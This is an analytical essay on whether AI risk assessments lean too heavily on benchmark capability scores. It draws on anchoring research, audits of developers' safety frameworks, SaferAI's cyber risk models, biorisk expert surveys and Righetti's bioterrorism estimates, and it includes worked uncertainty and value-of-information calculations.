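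Most participants in these studies worked alone on a short description. AI risk assessments can take weeks and involve a team, and the people writing them can look things up. Berthet considers the artificiality of short written cases a major shortcoming of research on professionals' biases.

Some evidence suggests that richer material does little to reduce the effect of anchors. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues compared, written cases of more than 1,000 words produced nearly the same difference between judgements made with high and low anchors as shorter cases did (0.91 against 0.95 standard deviations). In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents visit a real house and study a packet of information about it. The agents' valuations still followed the asking price, which the researchers had altered. Neither result covers judgements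 made after several weeks of work.

Engel describes experiments in which panels made fewer mistakes than individual judges, and combining the members' votes was enough to get the benefit. This works well when people make different mistakes. For example, five analysts might see the same benchmark score and all estimate 10 points too high because of it. If each estimate also has an independent random error of 15 points, averaging the five cuts the random error to about 7 points (15 ÷ √5), but the average is still 10 points too high.

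Researchers dispute whether professional economic forecasters, who get regular feedback, anchor on past figures. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, found that forecasts of monthly economic statistics stayed too close to the previous months' figures. Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, replied that this apparent bias was a statistical artefact, because forecasters use information that the anchoring test leaves out. They found that correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias didn't make them more accurate. The dispute shows that anchoring is hard to identify in the field, even with a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

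Feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. Berthet reports on ten years of quarterly surveys in which senior finance executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The ranges contained it only 36.3% of the time, even though the actual returns were public every year. This is overconfidence rather than anchoring, and predicting the market isn't an executive's main job.

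Analysts who estimate rare harms get far less feedback than that. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a particular catastrophic attack at 2% and another puts it at 4%. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 82% on the first estimate and about 66% on the second, so ten such years would favour the first analyst by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. An analyst who had anchored on a number twice as high as it should have been could work for a decade without finding out.

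## Whether AI risk assessments lean on capability scores

The charge that AI risk assessments lean too heavily on capability scores combines three claims. The first is that assessors measure capability more than anything else. The second is that they use capability to determine when a company acts. The third, and the only one about a biased estimate, is that the scores move the final risk estimate away from what all the evidence together would support.

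Jackson and colleagues come close to saying that AI risk estimates overweight what benchmarks can measure. They write that analysts often build attack scenarios in one project and do the statistics in another, so that quantification ends up "driven by data availability rather than causal relevance", which is a form of the streetlight effect. But they write this in their background discussion of existing methods and give no count of assessments to support it, and it isn't a conclusion of the 22 experts at their workshop. The experts broadly agreed on a narrower point, that evaluators should tailor benchmarks to particular risk scenarios. Jackson and colleagues also think that ignoring attackers and targets can make an estimate too low as well as too high, so they aren't claiming that assessments routinely exaggerate risk.

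Much of the evidence comes from one group. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk, co-wrote the workshop paper, an audit of company frameworks and both papers on SaferAI's method. SaferAI has an interest in promoting its alternative to capability thresholds, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. The audit's claims are easy to check because the companies' frameworks are public.

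### What the safety frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Only some of the criteria concern the balance between capability and other factors.

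| What a framework could contain | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways | Only Meta and xAI publish them |
| Probability or severity scores for those scenarios | No developer publishes them |
| A maximum acceptable risk that combines probability and severity | No developer states one |
| Monitoring of changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | Ten of twelve score 10% or below |
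| Numerical capability thresholds | Eight of twelve score 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No developer scores above 10% |

Most developers name a type of harm and a level of capability without publicly explaining how the capability would lead to the harm. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Few frameworks mention monitoring whether criminals are becoming more capable, or whether it is getting cheaper to get dangerous capabilities out of a model. Google DeepMind's and Meta's are partial exceptions. Meta acknowledges that money may become less of a barrier to misuse over time.

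Even published scenarios can be tied to skills that tests measure. One of Meta's describes an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. That comparison depends on black-market prices as well as on the model. But as an example of a relevant capability, Meta lists solving complex "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles, at a professional level.

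Two of the results fit the streetlight explanation poorly. First, capability thresholds dominate the frameworks, but most use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which give an analyst no number to anchor on. Second, no framework sets a numerical threshold for safeguards, which is odd if developers simply quantify whatever is easy to measure. A developer can count how often testers get past its filters about as easily as it can run a benchmark, and Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1% as the kind of target a framework could set. Companies may prefer to keep their discretion, which would explain why the thresholds for both capabilities and safeguards are vague.

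The audit covers only published documents, and developers may do more internally. It also uses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The rankings depend on what an auditor chooses to reward. Meta ranks slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this audit, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But whether a framework publishes a probability is mostly a matter of fact, so the audit is still good evidence that the frameworks describe capability in far more detail than the chance that anyone will use it.

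### Attackers described by what they can do

Where safety frameworks describe attackers, they focus mostly on skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker in the same twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Meta refers to "low and moderate skill actors" and Microsoft to people with a STEM education or a PhD. Magic, a smaller developer, is unusually specific, describing a malicious actor with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. OpenAI mentions terrorists and professional hackers, which hints at a motive. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all.

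Zhang's complaint is that these descriptions are too vague to design a test around, and the proposed remedy is a standard profile with six attributes:

- technical sophistication with AI
- prior knowledge of the harmful field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as laboratories or computers
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Infrastructure has four levels and the others have five each, which allows 12,500 profiles (5⁵ × 4). None of them includes a motive, because Zhang built the taxonomy from "capacities" that would help someone do harm with AI.

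One of Zhang's worked examples, the "Radicalized Graduate Researcher", is a microbiologist who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and is ideologically committed to causing harm. The title and description include the radicalisation, but the six scores don't measure it. A harmless graduate student with the same training, laboratory and bank balance would get the same score on five of them. The sixth is the time horizon, which Zhang defines as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, so it applies only to actors who already have one.

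The omission is reasonable for Zhang's purpose. To find out whether a model would help this person, an evaluator needs test participants with the right skills, whatever their politics. The profile helps the evaluator decide to recruit people with doctorates rather than second-year undergraduates, and to test planning rather than recall of facts. The omission would be a mistake if a developer treated a completed profile as an assessment of how likely an attack is.

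Zhang used records of real attackers. The financial levels draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. The time levels draw partly on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. Records like these could also help an analyst estimate how often people attempt attacks, but the taxonomy uses them only for how much attackers spend and how long they plan.

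### From benchmark scores to dollars of harm

Company frameworks rarely contain a final number that a benchmark score could distort. SaferAI's models do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method in six steps:

1. The modellers choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. They break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success.
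3. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, drawing on crime statistics, incident reports and case studies. A specialist reviews the result.
4. They pick a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which produces a range of possible yearly losses.

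Benchmark scores enter the estimate at the fifth step. An expert might estimate how likely a gang is to produce working malware if its AI system reliably solves a particular task and all easier ones, but usually fails on harder ones. The expert answers the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The modellers can then look up a real system's results and read off the corresponding risk.

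Murray and colleagues used only two benchmarks in the cyber models. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions and measures their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers considered about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them because they used multiple-choice questions or were marked by another AI system. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Estimates of how well AI helps with a phishing email therefore depended on how well it solves hacking tasks, as did estimates of how many criminals would join in.

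In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain why they chose benchmarks. They consider uplift studies and red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) the most comprehensive evidence, but expensive and soon out of date. They found incident reports involving AI too scarce, while benchmarks are "inexpensive and widely available". They are open about choosing benchmarks for convenience, but a better justification is that nobody can run an uplift study on a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas an expert can imagine a model that solves the hardest task in a benchmark.

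The method addresses the most basic complaint about capability thresholds, because it includes a figure for every factor in the product. However, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, as if safeguards didn't work, and they leave out defenders' reactions to AI-assisted attacks. Both choices raise the estimates. They defend these choices on the grounds that determined users can still get past most safeguards and that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

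### What the estimates look like

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates per round.

The nine experts disagreed most about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the amount of damage. That disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about the chance of success at each step stayed about the same. Part of the difference may again be arithmetical, but hard tasks seem to have given the experts fairly definite evidence about whether a break-in would work, and much less about how many people would attempt one.

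This is weak evidence against one kind of bias. If all the experts had used a shared rule of thumb to scale the number of attackers to the benchmark, they would have agreed more closely. But it doesn't rule out anchoring, because people who start from the same number can adjust away from it by different amounts.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, they used logarithms:

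share of a factor = log(its multiplier) ÷ sum of the absolute logs of all four multipliers

In a hypothetical case, AI doubles the number of actors, triples the chance of success, and raises attempts per actor by 20% and damage by 10%. Expected harm rises almost eightfold (2 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 7.92). On a log scale, the chance of success accounts for 53% of the rise, the number of actors for 33%, attempts for 9% and damage for 5%.

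In the results, no factor stood out across the nine scenarios, although attempts per actor was never the largest. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that linking everything to hacking benchmarks makes technical success dominate the other factors.

These results are hard to take at face value, however, because Murray and colleagues produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which people also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts were thus least reliable on the factors that benchmarks don't measure. Jackson and colleagues add that using a language model to estimate the risk of language models is somewhat circular.

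Giving attackers access to the best AI of late 2025 lowered the expected harm in two of the scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original experts did, which lowered the averages.

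### Signs of anchoring in the SaferAI studies

Murray and colleagues list anchoring among the limitations of their work, but they worry about anchoring on the finished model of a world without AI. A reviewer who receives a complete set of figures may correct them too little. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build models independently and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

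In one small check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that this reviewer would notice gross errors, but anchoring works mainly through figures that people find plausible. Someone can also reject a number as too high and still be influenced by it when choosing a replacement, as happened in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment.

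The way the tasks were presented may also have affected the estimates. The human experts saw all the benchmark tasks at once, and their estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty. The simulated experts considered each task separately, and their estimates sometimes fell when the task got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole list may have led people to give rising estimates. If so, the benchmark shaped the pattern of the estimates as well as informing them. But this compares people with a language model, and the two differ in many other ways. The question also logically requires rising estimates, because it assumes that a system that solves a harder task can solve the easier ones too.

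One expert gave the same estimate for one factor at every difficulty level. That could reflect carelessness or a considered view that the factor doesn't depend on hacking skill.

### The biorisk survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When the experts were asked to suppose that an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, their median estimate rose to 1.5%.

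A fivefold increase because of one test result looks like a strong case of leaning on a score, but it might also be a sensible response. Experts who think troubleshooting is the main obstacle for would-be attackers should raise their estimates a lot when that obstacle disappears. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its question singled out the test as the thing that had changed.

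The same experts also gave a lot of weight to defences. When they supposed that governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that AI developers had strong safeguards, their median estimate fell back to 0.4%. They wouldn't have lowered it so far if they had been thinking only about capability. They responded to whichever factor the question changed, which suggests that an assessment's emphasis depends heavily on the questions its designers ask.

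Researchers could instead ask experts to assume a result closer to the harm than a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical uplift study, in which AI raises the share of STEM undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. With this approach, experts no longer have to guess how a benchmark score translates into laboratory success, but they still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

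### When a high score doesn't settle the decision

Written policies mostly use capability to trigger action, but the decisions that follow depend on more than the score. Several developers have gone ahead despite high capability scores.

OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1-preview model is an early example. The model did well on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. Righetti objected that the published tests didn't clearly establish this. They consisted of questions and computer-based tasks, and none had novices attempt the laboratory work with the model's help. The null result of the later laboratory trial with 153 participants gives OpenAI's argument some support, but at the time the company was discounting the model's high scores because of a barrier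 it hadn't tested.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 raised a similar issue with higher stakes, because anyone can download the model's weights and OpenAI can't take them back. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI judged that the release could add new biological capabilities beyond those already available, and released the model. Other downloadable models performed about as well, so this release made less difference than the score alone would suggest.

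Some policies explicitly allow this kind of comparison. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues audited, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but dropped them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

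These cases are evidence against the claim that risk assessments overweight benchmark scores. If anything, the developers were too ready to set high scores aside. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to emphasise unmeasured obstacles that attackers would supposedly face, and outsiders have little means of checking them.

Anthropic now formally includes the other factors in its Risk Reports, such as the one from February 2026. That month, according to Zhang, the company acknowledged that even extensive evaluation hadn't let it confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". When tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to base its case for release on something else,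 so evidence about attackers and safeguards becomes more important, even if no one has collected it.

The documents support the claim that capability dominates both what developers measure and their written triggers, but they give less support to the claim that it dominates actual decisions. None of this evidence shows that scores bias the final estimate of risk, partly because so few assessments contain one.

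### An experiment that could detect the bias

The SaferAI studies and the biorisk survey can't show whether benchmark scores distort experts' other estimates, because no comparison group made the same estimates without seeing a benchmark. A randomised experiment could include one. All the experts would receive the same file on an AI-assisted attack, covering past incidents, likely attackers and typical defences. Half of them, chosen at random, would also see the model's benchmark scores. Everyone would then estimate the number of capable actors, how often they would attempt the attack, their chance of getting past defences and the harm from each successful attack.

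A score may be legitimate evidence about the future, since an expert who learns that a model is very good at hacking might reasonably expect more people to try hacking. The experiment should therefore include a question to which the score is irrelevant, such as how many attacks of this kind took place in the year before the model existed. If the group that saw the scores gave a higher figure for that year, the difference would be bias.

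For estimates about the future, a third group could read an accurate written description of the model's abilities instead of its scores. If the description contained the same information as the scores, any difference between the two groups' estimates would come from the numbers themselves. This would test whether risk specialists show the effect that Chang and colleagues found when people chose between job candidates.

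Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose that experts' estimates of the attempt rate typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, which is a standard deviation of one on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference between the groups, both on the logarithmic scale. If seeing the scores doubles the typical estimate, d is about 0.30 and each group needs about 173 people. SaferAI recruited nine. Even the biorisk survey's 68 participants, split in half, would reliably reveal only a difference of about fivefold.

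Asking each expert about several attacks would make the experiment much more practical. An expert could estimate the attempt rate for eight scenarios, each involving a different fictional AI system, and see benchmark scores for a random four of them. Comparing each expert's answers with and without scores removes the large differences between people who generally give high numbers and those who give low ones. If the variation within each person's answers were about half as large as the variation between people, around a dozen experts would be enough to detect a doubling. However, after seeing a few scores, experts might start to imagine scores for the other scenarios, which would make any bias look smaller than it is.

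## How much uncertainty a better capability measurement removes

Even if an experiment like that found no bias, developers could still be putting too much effort into capability tests. A better test makes a risk estimate more precise only if a large part of the estimate's uncertainty comes from uncertainty about capability. That share depends on how uncertain the other factors are.

### How uncertainty combines in a product

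Analysts' estimates of a risk factor can easily be several times too high or too low. An analyst who guesses 100 attempts a year might be 90% sure that the true number lies between 10 and 1,000, a 100-fold range. Statisticians often describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

When factors multiply, their logarithms add. If the factors are also independent, the variances of the logarithms add too. The width of a 90% range on a logarithmic scale is proportional to the standard deviation, so the same rule works for spans:

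(log span of product)² = (log span of capability)² + (log span of attempts)² + (log span of defence)²

As an invented example, suppose that an analyst's 90% ranges span tenfold for capability, 100-fold for attempts and tenfold for the chance of getting past defences, and that the harm per success is known. In base-10 logarithms, the spans are 1, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, and the square root of 6 is about 2.45, so the estimate of expected harm spans 10 to the power 2.45, or about 280-fold. This is less than the 10,000-fold span given by multiplying the three spans, because the factors are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction.

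| What the analyst learns | Span of the 90% range for expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 280-fold |
| Capability exactly | 170-fold |
| Attempts to a 50-fold range | 160-fold |
| Attempts to a tenfold range | 54-fold |
| Attempts exactly | 26-fold |

A perfect capability test would do slightly less for this estimate than evidence that merely halved the span for attempts, from 100-fold to 50-fold.

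The result depends on the ranges assumed. For an untested model, an analyst might start with a 1,000-fold range for capability. The range for expected harm would then be about 5,500-fold, and a test that narrowed the capability range to tenfold would cut it to 280-fold. Early capability tests can therefore be well worth running even if later ones add little.

The result also depends on assuming that capability and attempts are independent. Suppose the analyst thinks that if capability turns out higher than expected, attempts probably will too, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms. Expected harm then spans about a 670-fold range, because errors in the two factors tend to compound. Learning capability exactly cuts that range to 100-fold, since it also provides evidence about attempts. This is a good argument for capability testing if the analyst has some reason to believe in the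 correlation, which has to come from knowing how attackers respond to new tools.

Murray and colleagues calculated how much the whole distribution of estimated risk changes when one factor is fixed in SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They concluded that, unlike in the invented example, all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty. If four independent factors each span tenfold, their product spans 100-fold, and learning any one of them exactly narrows that to 54-fold. Capability would then deserve about as much attention as each of the other factors. However, the simulated experts behind most of these estimates agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, so they may have understated the uncertainty about actors, attempts and damage.

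Murray and colleagues also found that the range of estimated risk almost always widened as they assumed more capable AI. The human experts had seen what current systems can do, but had to guess how a system that solved every benchmark task would affect crime. An evaluator who finds that a model is more capable than expected may therefore become less certain about the risk.

### An estimate for epidemics caused by lone actors

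*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates all the factors for one route to harm, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six parameters and divides potential attackers into three groups by training. The main AI scenario combines the previously mentioned ten-percentage-point rise in laboratory success among science and engineering (STEM) graduates with satisfactory AI help in planning an attack.

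The table shows Righetti's central estimates for the four parameters that differ between the groups. An arrow marks a change between the baseline and the AI scenario.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the training and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
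| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The other two parameters are a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people, and an average of about 2.5 million deaths if it does.

The third row of the table evidently gives success rates, although Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the chapter on this parameter, Righetti treats the figures, 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups, as success rates and argues that PhDs would cope better with practical obstacles. He also multiplies the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus by 65% to get about 22,000 who could carry out an attack. Reading the row as a failure rate would imply that PhDs are caught twice as often as untrained people, and would raise the risk in the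 AI scenario to about 2.4% a year, more than double the published figure.

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between parameters. Righetti estimated the number of people mostly from US degree statistics, scaled up to the world, and the number of deaths from natural epidemics. No public study had measured how well non-experts perform in the laboratory, so Righetti estimated laboratory success from expert judgement and comparisons such as error rates in surgery. Attempt rates were even harder to estimate. Comparisons with past attempts to acquire unconventional weapons gave an estimate of about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, while plots against US presidents gave 0.1 per million people.

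The biorisk survey, which Righetti helped to run, provided expert judgement on several parameters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Righetti gave the survey less weight than historical comparisons when estimating attempts, because some answers seemed unreasonably high.

Righetti combines all this in a simulation and puts the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, the risk rises to about 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. For these figures, Righetti assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

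Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the median among the experts alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning. Righetti acknowledges that giving them more information also anchored them. The reviewers also made quick estimates before they read the evidence on each parameter. Comparing those with their final answers would show how far they moved towards Righetti's figures, although some of the movement would reflect what they learned from the evidence.

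### Which parameters make the estimate uncertain

Righetti attributes the wide ranges mainly to uncertainty about attempt rates among PhDs and about the worst epidemics. The rule for combining spans gives a rough check on the role of attempt rates. The check is rough because the rule assumes that every parameter is lognormal and independent, which is only approximately true here.

For PhDs, the 90% ranges are tenfold for both the number of people and laboratory success, 2.5-fold for success outside the laboratory, 100-fold for attempts and fourfold for the chance of an epidemic. Combined, they give a range of about 360-fold for the yearly risk from this group. Knowing laboratory success exactly would reduce that to about 220-fold, while narrowing the range for attempts to tenfold would reduce it to about 75-fold. These results are close to those in the invented example.

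The result is different for STEM graduates. Their laboratory success rate is much less certain, ranging 40-fold from 0.1% to 4%. The risk from this group spans about 675-fold. Knowing the laboratory success rate exactly would cut that to about 215-fold, nearly as much of a reduction as narrowing the range for attempts to tenfold, which would leave 170-fold. This group also accounts for most of the extra risk in the AI scenario. A large, realistic laboratory trial would therefore be well worth running.

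No benchmark provides that knowledge, however. A model's score on written questions about laboratory work doesn't show how many people could do the work with the model's help, so most of the 40-fold range might remain. Even a trial would last a fixed time, whereas real attackers decide when to give up. Righetti estimates from historical cases and the survey that about a third of those who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. The surveyed experts' median estimates imply that 85% of successes among STEM graduates would come from people who persisted for at least six months. The laboratory success rate therefore depends partly on determination, which is closer to intent than to capability.

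A wide range also doesn't always mean that more research would help. Righetti considers the evidence on epidemic severity strong, yet the range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Much of that spread exists because some epidemics are far worse than others. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance and can't be reduced by study. Their example is the highest water level that a flood barrier will face. Engineers can, however, learn more about the barrier's strength by inspecting it. Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over the chance element before asking which unknowns deserve further work.

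### When the attempt rate cancels

A developer might reply that it only has to decide about its own model, so what matters is how much that model changes the risk. Unchanged factors cancel from this comparison, just as they do when an analyst compares two years. If the model affects only capability, the ratio is:

risk with the model ÷ risk without it = (N₁ × a × p₁ × h) ÷ (N₀ × a × p₀ × h) = (N₁ × p₁) ÷ (N₀ × p₀)

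The risk is N × a × p × h, where N is the number of capable people, a the attempt rate, p the chance of success and h the harm per success. If a model doesn't change the attempt rate, a cancels when the risk with the model is divided by the risk without it, so the 100-fold uncertainty about attempts doesn't affect the ratio. An analyst who can't estimate the absolute risk to within a factor of 280 might still be fairly confident that the model multiplies it by two to four.

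This is the best argument for concentrating on capability, since it holds even if attackers are important. It also fits how developers compare a new model with its predecessor, or with what people can do using the internet. Uplift studies produce this sort of comparison.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions. It recommends that companies use limits on risk to help choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. Day-to-day decisions would then need only capability tests. But somebody still has to decide how capable a model must be before the risk is too high, and that depends on how many people would misuse it.

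### Where the argument fails

The ratio can't show whether the risk is large enough to act on, so other industries set absolute limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Their own example of a risk threshold for AI also limits the increase in risk, measured in percentage points.

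An absolute risk estimate depends heavily on the attempt rate, as Righetti's figures show. Multiplying the central estimates gives 0.17% a year for the baseline and 1.38% for the AI scenario. (The published figures of 0.15% and 1.05% differ slightly because they are medians from a simulation.) If attempt rates stay at their baseline levels, the AI scenario gives 0.81%, an increase of 0.64 percentage points. If every attempt rate is ten times lower, the AI scenario is still about 4.7 times the baseline, but the increase is only 0.064 points. The developer's uplift study would be the same in both cases, but the lower attempt rates would justify much less spending on safeguards.

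Comparing each new model with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use inconsistent baselines to estimate how much a model changes risk, and that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 20%, each increase looks modest, but the final risk is more than six times the original.

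There is no ratio to apply when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues consider an attack that nobody currently attempts, such as unskilled hackers going after a uranium processing plant. The analyst can't get an estimate by multiplying zero, so they would have to estimate the number of attempts from scratch.

#### Groups with different skills

A less obvious problem is that the attempt rate cancels only if everyone has the same one, or if AI helps everyone equally. In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles laboratory success for PhDs but raises it 11-fold for STEM graduates and tenfold for other people. The overall ratio is an average of these three numbers, weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk. PhDs account for about 70% of that risk because they are more skilled and more likely to try, so the average is close to their figure:

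0.70 × 2 + 0.23 × 11 + 0.08 × 10 ≈ 4.7

If all three groups were equally likely to try, the ratio would be about 9.4. If PhDs were 100 times as likely to try as anyone else, it would be about 2.5. Both calculations use the same capability figures, so even perfect uplift studies would leave the ratio uncertain by a factor of nearly four. Removing this uncertainty would require knowing the groups' relative attempt rates, but not their absolute rates.

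The reviewers' estimates give little sign that the ratio is easier to agree on than the risk itself. Righetti put the risk in the AI scenario at about 1%, and the median expert put it at 0.6%, a difference of less than a factor of two. Their implied ratios were seven and three, respectively. These figures compare medians, though, and the individual reviewers may have disagreed much more about the level of risk than about its growth.

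#### When capability changes attempts or defences

Righetti's AI scenario doubles the attempt rates of STEM graduates and other people. He reasons that some would be more willing to try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. The doubling raises the estimate from 0.81% to 1.38% a year, which is nearly half of the total increase, but no capability test could confirm this assumption. Some reviewers did not raise attempt rates at all, and one called doing so too speculative.

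These numbers depend slightly on the rates in the row on success outside the laboratory. With the lower rates from Righetti's chapter, the baseline is 0.16%, and the AI scenario gives 0.68% if the number of attempts stays fixed or 1.13% if it doubles. Doubling the attempts still accounts for nearly half of the increase from 0.16% to 1.13%.

Righetti also varied the parameters for STEM graduates separately and together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only the laboratory success rate was raised to about 10%, and below 33,000 when only the attempt rate was raised to one per million. They exceeded 100,000 when both were raised. An analyst who tests capability and assumes that nothing else changes would miss this interaction.

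AI could also have little effect on the number of attempts, or reduce it. When Murray and colleagues' simulated experts estimated attempts per actor, they mentioned a greater risk of detection and infrastructure shortages as reasons AI might not increase the number much.

Defences can change as well, so the full ratio is:

change in risk = change in capable actors × change in attempt rate × change in chance of success × change in harm per success

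Suppose a model doubles the number of capable people and would triple their chance of success against last year's defences. If nothing else changes, the risk rises sixfold. If each capable person also makes twice as many attempts, the risk rises 12-fold, but if defenders then use AI to halve the chance of success, the increase is sixfold again. A capability test run against last year's defences gives the same result in all three cases.

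The cancellation argument still partly holds. The analyst needs to know how much attempts and defences have changed, which may be easier than knowing their levels. An analyst might not know whether one capable person in 1,000 or one in 100,000 attempts an attack, but still have good reason to doubt that the rate has more than tripled since last year.

### Which measurement is worth paying for

If an analyst only wants an accurate estimate and measures error by its square, the value of learning a factor is how much it is expected to reduce the variance. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019) uses this measure to choose which parameters in health models to study further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar one to find which of six inputs matter most in forecasting whether AI progress will run away.

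A developer has to make decisions as well as estimates, however, and a factor can affect an estimate a lot without affecting the decision. Straub and colleagues illustrate this with three possible sites for storing Swiss nuclear waste. Engineers want to know how likely erosion is to expose the waste within a million years. Some unknowns could change that probability substantially without changing which site is best, while others with smaller effects could tip the choice. Straub and colleagues therefore measure the value of information about a factor as:

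expected outcome of the best decision after learning the factor − expected outcome of the best decision now

Because real studies leave some doubt, this is the most that research on the factor could be worth on average.

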